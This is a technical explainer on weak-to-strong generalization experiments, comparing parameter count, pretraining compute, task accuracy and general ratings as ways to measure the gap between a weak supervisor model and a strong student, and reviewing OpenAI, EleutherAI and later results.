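# Defining and measuring the capability gap between a weak supervisor and a strong student

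## The models being compared and the quantities that could separate them

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from labels that a less capable model produced, and ends up better at the task than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Researchers usually report their results against "the gap" between the two models. Some mean a difference in size, and others mean a difference in training effort, test scores or general ability. A result can look quite different depending on which they chose.

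Researchers train strong models on weak models' labels because of a problem in how people supervise AI. In one of the main methods for steering a language model, people rate the model's answers, and further training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so they would be weak supervisors of that model.

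Human supervision of a superhuman system is hard to study directly, because scoring the outcome requires correct answers, and nobody has them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous problem in which a small model stands in for the human, a large model stands in for the superhuman system, and the task has known answers.

The training procedure rewards the large model for agreeing with the small one even when the small one is wrong, so *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it counterintuitive that the large model does more than imitate. The hope that it can do more rests on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have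 to draw out that knowledge, and flawed labels might be good enough.

Researchers still use the method. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes it as a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used it as the test problem for a team of AI agents doing safety research.

### The three-step setup

An experiment requires two pretrained models, one small and one large, and a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. It involves three training runs.

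1. The experimenter fine-tunes the small model on correct labels, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels a fresh set of examples, and the experimenter fine-tunes the large model on those labels. This model is the strong student.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling.

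In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. The split matters because a model's predictions on its own training examples would overstate its ability. The labels are probabilities, so the student might receive a 0.7 probability that an answer is correct instead of the plain yes in an answer key. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) presents the same three steps as the pipeline that later work adopted.

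Burns and colleagues intend the strong ceiling to capture "everything the strong model knows" about the task, but it is the score of one training run and changes with the training recipe. When they gave some students an extra round of training on the text of the task, they gave the ceiling model the same round so that the students would not have an advantage over the model they were measured against.

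Three scores come out of this, and Burns and colleagues combine them into a fraction, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test examples right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student fitted to weak labels should become a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of 0. A positive PGR therefore depends on the student failing to copy the supervisor perfectly from limited data.

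PGR does not show how far apart the two models were. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling of 80% also give 0.5, though the supervisor is only two points below the ceiling. To find out whether weak supervision gets harder as the student becomes more capable relative to its supervisor, an experimenter must measure the distance between them separately and plot PGR against it. The graph then involves two gaps, the accuracy gap in the denominator of PGR and whichever measure of distance the experimenter puts on the horizontal axis.

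### Four candidates for the horizontal axis

Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the network. It is the easiest of the four to look up because it is often in the model's name. Lang and colleagues, for example, use Qwen-1.8B as a supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, with 1.8 and 14 billion parameters. There are two conventions for counting parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that one well-known study of how models improve with scale left out the embedding layers (the tables that turn words and positions into vectors), while another counted everything. The choice matters mostly for small models. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries with vectors of length 768 takes up about 38 million parameters, nearly a third of a model with 124 million. The same vocabulary takes up less than one per cent of a 70-billion-parameter model, even if the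 vectors are ten times as long. Leaving out the embeddings therefore shrinks the small model by a much larger fraction than the large one, which widens the relative gap between them.

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into pretraining. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

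where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much again. That makes six. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) traces the rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still works with it. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

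A model with half Chinchilla's parameters and twice its training tokens would take the same compute to train. If developers instead keep to Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so two models that differ tenfold in parameters differ a hundredfold in compute. Papers do not always distinguish size from compute. Lang and colleagues, for example, name their models by size but describe the pairs as having different "gaps in compute".

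Task accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right, and the gap is the strong ceiling minus the supervisor's score, 20 points in the example above. The gap depends on the task, so the same two models could be 20 points apart on science questions and two points apart at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Interpreting a score also requires knowing what random guessing would achieve. Burns and colleagues turned their language tasks into balanced yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%, so a supervisor at 60% is only ten points above chance. Accuracy also doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong.

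A general rating expresses a model's broad ability as one number. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses "general Elo" to mean broad competence. As a proxy, which it acknowledges is imperfect, it uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Another kind of general rating is a capability index fitted to benchmark results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into such an index, which gives models higher scores for doing better on harder tests.

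### Resources and performance

Parameters and compute are resources that a developer puts into a model, while accuracy and ratings describe how well the model performs. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, connect the two sides with a simple equation:

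capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the capability that a model gains from a given multiplication of its compute, and b stands for the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. Subtracting the weak model's equation from the strong model's gives

capability gap = k × log(strong compute / weak compute) + (strong b − weak b)

Within one model family, where every model uses the same recipe, the last term is zero. The performance gap is then the logarithm of the compute ratio on another scale, so it makes little difference which of the two an experimenter reports. Across families, the last term can be large, and it can be positive or negative.

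The relationship between compute and capability also changes with time. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range is wide, from no fall to a fiftyfold one. If the sixfold figure is right, two models that used equal compute two years apart have no compute gap, but they differ in capability as much as two models from one family whose compute differs 36-fold.

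The distinction also matters for humans supervising superhuman models, the case these experiments stand in for. A human supervisor has no parameter count or comparable pretraining compute, so a trend in PGR measured against compute has to be translated into performance before it applies to people. Burns and colleagues nevertheless state one assumption of their plan for aligning superhuman systems in terms of compute. They assume that weak supervision may only have to bridge, say, four orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which is roughly compute adjusted for better algorithms. How reassuring that is depends on how large a difference in performance four orders of magnitude makes.

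### Three demands on a measure

An experimenter who wants to predict PGR for a new pair of models, or to pick pairs at chosen distances, needs to know the gap before the experiment. Parameter count and compute meet this requirement when the developer has published them. Strictly speaking, the accuracy gap does not, because it depends on the strong ceiling, which is one of the experiment's three training runs. For a task that humans cannot evaluate, there would also be no correct labels to train the ceiling on. Ratings meet the requirement only partly, because the public votes behind published ratings mostly compare finished chat assistants, while the strong student usually starts as a pretrained model that nobody has voted on.

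*It orders models from different families correctly.* This matters because many experimenters use whatever open models are available rather than models from one family. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues pair a Qwen1.5 chat model of 0.5 billion parameters with a Qwen3 base model of 4 billion. They wanted a substantial performance gap, a supervisor better than chance and models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The parameter counts differ eightfold, but that ratio doesn't account for the larger model coming from a later generation with a different recipe. Ho and colleagues also concede that one model may be better at coding but worse at understanding images, in which case no single number orders the pair correctly for both.

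*Equal gaps mean similar things at different levels.* A rising or falling line on a graph is only informative if a step at the left end of the axis is comparable to a step at the right end. Accuracy has an obvious difficulty here. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

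with a setting how steep the curve is. Take a = 1 and a difficulty of zero. Raising capability from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 50% to 73%, and raising it from 3 to 4 lifts the score from 95% to 98%. The same step in capability is worth 23 points in the middle of the curve and 3 points near the top. The steepness also differs from one benchmark to another, as Epoch AI notes in converting its index back into expected scores, so ten points on one test needn't match ten points on the next.

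The natural way to compare parameters or compute is by ratio, but treating every factor of ten alike assumes that k stays the same from the smallest models to the largest. Ratings avoid some of this problem. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit of their scale arbitrarily, by reference to a single benchmark, so only differences between models are meaningful. In Elo, a given difference in points corresponds to the same expected win rate anywhere on the scale. But we can't tell from the Elo formula whether a student 400 points ahead of its supervisor is as hard to supervise at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

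## Pretraining compute as the gap in OpenAI's GPT-4 family experiments

The original weak-to-strong experiments plotted pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. Burns and colleagues could do this because OpenAI had a series of base models (models with pretraining and no further training) built in the same way as GPT-4 at much smaller scales. The series spans seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, with GPT-4 at the top, and all its models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. It does not include the models publicly known as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the results is a small member of the GPT-4 series roughly comparable to GPT-2.

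The plots show each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The students' axis runs from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and the supervisors lie between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1. Burns and colleagues call this quantity "size" in their captions, which is easy to misread as parameter count. If OpenAI used the same number of training tokens per parameter for every model, a 10⁷-fold difference in compute would correspond to only about a 3,000-fold difference in parameters.

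Using fractions of GPT-4's compute also makes it possible to compare supervisor and student without knowing how much compute GPT-4 took. Epoch AI puts it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a low-precision estimate based on the hardware and the length of the training run. By that estimate, the smallest supervisors took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An error in the estimate would change every model's figure by the same factor, leaving the ratio between supervisor and student unchanged.

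### Why compute orders models within a family

Ho and colleagues' equation implies that compute should put models in the right order when they share a training recipe, and the models in OpenAI's series roughly share one.

A test that Epoch AI ran for a different purpose gives some idea of how well this works. To estimate the compute of models whose developers had not published it, Epoch fitted S-shaped curves relating compute to benchmark scores and used them to infer compute from scores. It checked the method by withholding the known compute of some models and estimating it. Three models from Meta's Llama 3 family had used 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the estimates were 3.5 × 10²³, 2.0 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁵. The middle estimate is about three times too high, but the estimates rank the models correctly.

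The same check put two models from different developers in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V2 had used 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as Qwen2's 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the estimates from their scores were 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2. This is only a handful of models, and the Llama models were further apart in compute, which makes them easier to put in order. Still, the result is what one would expect if a shared recipe is what makes compute a good guide to performance.

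Even within a family, the model with more pretraining compute isn't more capable on every task. Burns and colleagues found some language datasets on which the strong ceiling eventually falls as models get larger. On those datasets, the compute gap between supervisor and student keeps growing after the performance gap has begun to shrink. Their main plots show the median over all the language tasks, which hides such cases.

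### Results on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

The language tasks are 22 public datasets that cover areas such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and drawing inferences from a text. When Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels in the ordinary way, almost every student outperformed its supervisor. Median PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the student's compute, which widens the gap, and with the supervisor's, which narrows it, so PGR on these tasks can't depend on the size of the gap alone.

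With GPT-4 as the student, a GPT-2-level supervisor typically led to a PGR of about half, while the smallest supervisor in the series led to about 25%. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the slowdown in model size, equates 10²⁷ operations with a million repeats of GPT-2's training run, which implies about 10²¹ for GPT-2. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, GPT-2's training compute is then a little over four orders of magnitude below GPT-4's, and the smallest supervisor's is seven below. If "GPT-2-level" refers to compute, using a supervisor with about three orders of magnitude less compute roughly halved the PGR.

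In the chess experiments, the models saw the moves leading up to a puzzle from the website Lichess and had to write the best next move. The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and then labeled another 50,000 for the students. All the models were tested on 5,000 more. PGR again rose with the supervisor's compute, from close to zero for the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in compute. But widening the gap by pairing the same supervisor with a larger student lowered PGR on chess, whereas it had raised PGR on the language tasks.

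The chess students also knew a good deal about chess before weak supervision. GPT-4's pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so Burns and colleagues compared the students with the same models before fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without any training on puzzles.

PGR does not show whether training lowered the student's score, because it measures the student's gain over the supervisor and ignores the student's score before training. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student solves 25% after training on the supervisor's labels. PGR is 15/70, or about 0.21, which looks like modest success. But if the student could already solve 35% before this training, its score has dropped by ten points. Such a drop becomes more likely as the compute gap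 grows, because more pretraining compute raises the student's initial score but doesn't improve the supervisor's labels.

Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with the cutoff for "easy" set at a difficulty rating between 800 and 1300. These models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles, rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. A weak supervisor probably gets easy puzzles right more often than hard ones, so even its correct labels might similarly help a strong student mainly on easy puzzles.

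The third task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use it to train chat assistants. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's private dataset of human preferences from ChatGPT's development. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the student had only slightly more compute than its supervisor. As the gap grew, PGR did not clearly rise as it had on the language tasks, or fall as it had on chess.

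These low percentages are computed from small differences in accuracy. The plotted accuracies all fall between roughly 60% and 72%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling can't be much more than 12 points. If the gap is ten points, one extra point for the student raises PGR from 10% to 20%. Detecting a weak trend in reward modelling would therefore require precise scores, but PGR is clearly low in general.

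It is not known why the three tasks differ. Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent comparisons between two replies, while many of the language tasks resemble material they have seen. Simple science questions like those in one of the datasets were probably in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. With five correct examples in a prompt, the largest models also did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after full fine-tuning, while most of the smaller models did poorly. So a student with more compute is both further from its supervisor and easier to get right answers from. Measuring the gap in compute cannot separate these two effects, and the greater ease of getting right answers would raise PGR on the language tasks.

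How often a student agrees with its supervisor doesn't explain the difference between tasks either. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often on all three tasks. If lower agreement were enough to raise PGR, PGR should have risen on all three.

The training procedures also differed. The language students trained for up to two passes through the data, with early stopping based on how well they matched weak labels on held-out examples. The chess students trained for five passes and the reward models for one, both without early stopping. Burns and colleagues found that too much training on weak labels hurts most when the gap is wide. In reward modelling, students close to their supervisors typically kept improving throughout training, while students far above their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing a single pass. Five passes without early stopping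 could therefore have made the downward trend on chess steeper, although nobody has tested this by rerunning the chess experiment with the language-task procedure.

### How the training method changes the trend

The clearest evidence that the trend is not a property of the gap itself comes from changing the method while keeping the models the same. Burns and colleagues did this on the language tasks with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The confidence loss is

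loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, student's own yes-or-no answer)

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for putting too little probability on the target. The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. The second pulls it towards its own answer, rounded to a plain yes or no. The weight α sets the balance between them.

The formula is equivalent to training on a single label that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, and the student predicts that it is correct, which counts as 1. With α at 0.5, the student's target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which favours "yes" even though the supervisor's label favoured "no". The experimenters raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student starts learning the task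 from the supervisor's labels before its own predictions gain much weight.

For the pair with the widest gap, the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, whose gap was narrower, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. PGR therefore rises more steeply with the gap under the confidence loss than under ordinary training. A plausible reason is that a student with a million times its supervisor's compute is usually right when the two disagree, whereas the loss would often reinforce the mistakes of a student that is barely ahead.

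Some of that steepness may come from the settings. Burns and colleagues let α rise to 0.75 for the largest students but only to 0.5 for all others, so the method changes with student size. The loss also rounds the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch count as "yes". This assumes the datasets are balanced, which a real supervisor would not always know. The assumption made little difference for most pairs but a significant one in a few settings. However, Burns and colleagues tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, without using GPT-4, so the result at the widest gap is not simply a product of tuning on that pair.

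On chess, a wide compute gap was less of an obstacle when intermediate models bridged it, a method called bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. The chess experiments used two intermediate models, with a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Under ordinary training, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap widened. With bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained the most, although the total compute gap between the first supervisor and the final student was the same. Preliminary experiments found only small gains from bootstrapping on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, where wider gaps had not lowered PGR.

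In reward modelling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when Burns and colleagues first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. Adding early stopping at the best moment, which is cheating because it requires the correct labels, brought PGR to about 30–40%, in the range of the chess and language results under ordinary training. A plot of PGR against compute therefore depends on the models, task and training method, and anyone who extrapolates the line assumes that the method stays the same too.

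### Compute as a measure of newer models

OpenAI's models were unusually well suited to comparison by pretraining compute because they were all base models trained with the same recipe, and OpenAI knew how much compute each had used. Few comparisons between recent models meet these conditions.

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished product. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this began to change around September 2024 with the techniques behind reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

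In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could get equally good models by spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training, or $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind. A pretraining axis would place the two models a factor of ten apart. Adding post-training to the total barely helps, because $202 million and $22 million still differ by a factor of nine. The total counts all compute equally, even though a unit of compute used for the new kind of post-training improves performance much more than a unit used for pretraining.

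Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. It calls GPT-5 "the odd one out" among the GPT models, though its conclusion about compute is an inference because OpenAI has not confirmed the figures. If compute defined the capability gap, GPT-4.5 would be the strong student and GPT-5 the weak supervisor. In a coding experiment, those roles would be reversed, and the strong ceiling might well be lower than the supervisor's score.

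The problem is much smaller if both models are base models, as they were in the GPT-4 series. But many researchers use a finished chat or reasoning model as the supervisor because it follows instructions and can label data without further training. That model's pretraining compute then understates how good its labels are.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. The same model can score higher when allowed to reason for longer, even though its pretraining compute stays the same. For this reason, Epoch AI declines to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. A weak-to-strong experiment with a reasoning supervisor would at least have to report how much compute the supervisor was allowed per label.

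Training compute is also hard to find out. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. For several of the closed ones, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it had too little information for a direct estimate, so it inferred compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are also circular here, because PGR is plotted against compute to get a measure of the gap that doesn't depend on performance, and compute inferred from benchmark scores does depend on it.

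Compute estimates can be too uncertain to show which of two models used more. In its estimates of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI uses a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o. Its estimate for the original GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, falls inside that range, so GPT-4o may have used more or less compute than GPT-4. A factor of two or five hardly matters across seven orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal when comparing two frontier models from the same year.

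It is also unclear which operations to count. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. The same question arises when the models belong to different companies. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. If those exchanges improved MiniMax's models, some of their ability comes from Anthropic's compute.

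Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of money spent, and the shares of operations would differ somewhat because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently. Much of the remaining spending goes on finding better recipes. This improves the recipe term in Ho and colleagues' equation, so it makes the final model more capable without adding to that model's training compute.

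For the newest models, the only available information is often about hardware. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its current flagship on 100,000 graphics processors over 90 to 120 days, or 216 to 288 million processor-hours. Converting that to operations requires multiplying by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed the training run used. Denain and Wu assume a share of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and less for reinforcement learning. That range alone more than doubles the uncertainty, and the result still wouldn't show how much of the training was pretraining.

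Compute is easiest to estimate when a model's developer publishes both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Epoch AI rates its figure for Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as high precision for this reason. Researchers outside the large companies mostly work with open models of this kind, and the parameter count is usually the number they can find most easily.

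## Parameter count as the gap in experiments with open models

Studies that use open models, whose weights anyone can download, usually state the gap in parameters, such as "0.5B to 8B", where B means billion. Parameter count leaves out how much data each model was trained on, which varies widely between developers.

### EleutherAI's replication

Scherlis and colleagues (2024) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated OpenAI's language-task experiments with one pair of open models. The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the strong student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The team used the same 22 datasets as Burns and colleagues, but split one into two versions (science questions with and without a supporting passage) and added two more, for a total of 25.

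They scored the models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The formula for PGR stays the same, but the values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are based on accuracy.

The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the student still had sixteen times as many parameters as its supervisor, but the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored above 0.999. The team dropped these datasets because calculating PGR would have meant dividing by the performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which was almost zero.

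The team also tested the confidence loss, which had raised PGR so much for OpenAI's widest pair. With α at 0.5, it beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI considers this weak evidence of a benefit. Two standard statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting only wins and losses would make the evidence look stronger, because a method equally likely to win or lose on each dataset would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of each difference, so the confidence loss probably hurt performance more on the five datasets where it did worse than it helped on a typical dataset where it did better.

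### Converting parameters into compute

The experiment can't show a trend because it used only one pair of models. To compare their result with OpenAI's, the team estimated where the pair would lie on OpenAI's plot of the confidence loss. The axes of that plot show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the team converted parameters into compute. They assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count.

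The supervisor has 1/4,000 of the 2 trillion parameters assumed for GPT-4, and the student has 1/250. That corresponds to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of GPT-4's compute for the supervisor and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the student, so a 16-fold difference in parameters is a 256-fold difference in compute. OpenAI's confidence loss had little effect in that part of the plot, so the small effect in the replication seemed unsurprising.

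The actual token counts give a different ratio. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) includes a table of parameters and training tokens for 77 open models, collected from papers and other public information. It lists 2.4 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 0.5B and 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. The usual formula then gives

supervisor: 6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations

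student: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The ratio is 100 rather than 256 because the student trained on about six times as many tokens as its supervisor, not 16 times as many. The difference is minor on an axis that spans seven orders of magnitude.

The positions of the two models relative to GPT-4 change far more. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, as Epoch AI estimates, the supervisor used about 3 × 10⁻⁴ of its compute and the student about 3 × 10⁻². EleutherAI's conversion put the supervisor too low by a factor of about 5,000 and the student by about 2,000. Developers train small open models on much more data than they would if data scaled in proportion to parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and Qwen1.5 0.5B on 4,800, whereas Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 implies less than one if the model has 2 trillion parameters.

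Test scores also suggest that the original placement was too low. In the same table, Llama 3 8B scores 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects with four options per question. A model with 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's compute would have used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Pythia-1B, an older open model, used about five times as many and scores 24%, no better than guessing. The higher placement is also inexact because Llama 3 and GPT-4 have different recipes.

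EleutherAI's explanation for the small effect may still be right, because a gap of 100 or 256 times is far narrower than the gap at which the confidence loss helped OpenAI's students most. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

### When the squared rule holds

Whether training compute grows with the square of parameter count depends on how much data the developer used for each model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) plots compute and parameter count against each other for several model series. A series forms a straight line if all its models trained on the same number of tokens, and a series trained on more data lies further towards higher compute.

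The table below compares six pairs. The figures for Cerebras-GPT and Gemma 2 come from *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), and the compute figure for Qwen3-4B comes from *UberWeb* (2026). The rest come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

| Smaller and larger model | Parameter ratio | Parameter ratio squared | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 5.2 | 27 | 25 |
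| Gemma 2 2B and 27B | 10.4 | 109 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 77 | 8.8 |
| Pythia 1B and 12B | 12 | 144 | 12 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama 3 8B | 16 | 256 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B | 8 | 64 | 120 |

The squared rule works for Cerebras-GPT, whose models all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It fails for Llama 3 and Pythia, where every size trained on the same number of tokens, so compute grows in direct proportion to parameters. In Gemma 2, compute grows faster than parameters but slower than their square.

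The last two rows are pairs from weak-to-strong experiments. The first is EleutherAI's, and the second corresponds to the pair Wen and colleagues used in the Anthropic project, where the supervisor was a chat version of the same small Qwen model. EleutherAI's gap is twice as wide in parameters, but Anthropic's is slightly wider in compute, because Qwen3-4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used more compute than Llama 3 8B despite being half its size. On a graph combining the two projects' results, the order of these pairs would depend on whether the axis showed parameters or compute.

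The same problem is clearer with two of Meta's models. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its training on 2 trillion tokens took only 17% more computation (8.4 × 10²³ operations). Their scores are fairly close, with Llama 2 70B ahead on MMLU (70% to 66%) and Llama 3 8B ahead on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (38% to 30%). An experimenter who chose Llama 2 70B as the strong student and Llama 3 8B as the weak supervisor would report a wide gap in parameters, but the supervisor might well be the better model on a coding task.

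Models with the same parameter count can also differ in capability. Llama 2 7B is almost the same size as Llama 3 8B but scores 22 points lower on MMLU, at 44%. Part of that difference could come from better data or training methods in the newer model, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects from that of the number of training tokens. Isolating the effect of token count requires pretraining runs that vary size and tokens separately.

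### A study with several supervisor and student sizes

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) examines how the gap between the models affects the student's improvement, and describes the gap by size. The supervisor is a small chat model that writes whole answers to users' requests. The experimenters first train it further on preferences between answers. When it then writes answers for the student, the method favours words to which the model gives a higher probability after this training than before, since these are likely to reflect what the training taught. The student learns to imitate the resulting answers and then to prefer them to its own.

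The study measures the student on AlpacaEval 2, which has about 805 varied requests, and Arena-Hard, which has more difficult ones drawn largely from Chatbot Arena. On both, a version of GPT-4 judges whether the student's answer is better than a reference answer from GPT-4. The reported average combines four win rates, a raw rate and a rate corrected for length or style on each benchmark. The result is the number of points a student gains over its starting score, which can't be read as PGR because there is no strong ceiling.

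A 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one, so a narrower gap helped. But a 7B student with a 3B supervisor gained more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor, even though its parameter gap was slightly wider (a ratio of 2.3 compared with 2). The study concludes that smaller gaps help and that larger students make better use of weak supervision.

Only the first of these comparisons changes just one model. In the second, the student grows from 3B to 7B while the supervisor grows from 1.5B to 3B, so the larger gain could come from either change. Comparing a 3B and a 7B student under the same 1.5B supervisor would better isolate the effect of student size.

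The study's main results allow that kind of comparison with a 3B supervisor, since they include experiments where the supervisor and student start as the same 3B model and others where the student is larger.

| Model family | Student | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 22.8 | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 35.2 | 52.7 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 21.8 | 34.6 | 12.8 |
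| Llama 3 | 8B | 26.5 | 41.6 | 15.1 |

The larger student gained less in the Qwen family but more in the Llama family. The study reports that gains were larger without a size gap, which is true of the average over both families but not of Llama. The students also started at different win rates, and a 15-point gain from 22 may not mean the same thing as one from 35. These results don't support a general rule about parameter gaps.

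A bigger problem with using size here is that the weak supervisors weren't clearly weaker than the students. After extra preference training on judgements from a separate 8B reward model, the 3B Qwen supervisor averaged 37.8, while the 7B student averaged 35.2 before any weak supervision. The 3B Llama supervisor likewise beat the 8B student on all four win rates before that student had any weak supervision. Parameter count therefore put supervisor and student in the wrong order on the abilities the study measured. A 7B supervisor and a 7B student aren't equal in ability either, because only the supervisor has had the extra training.

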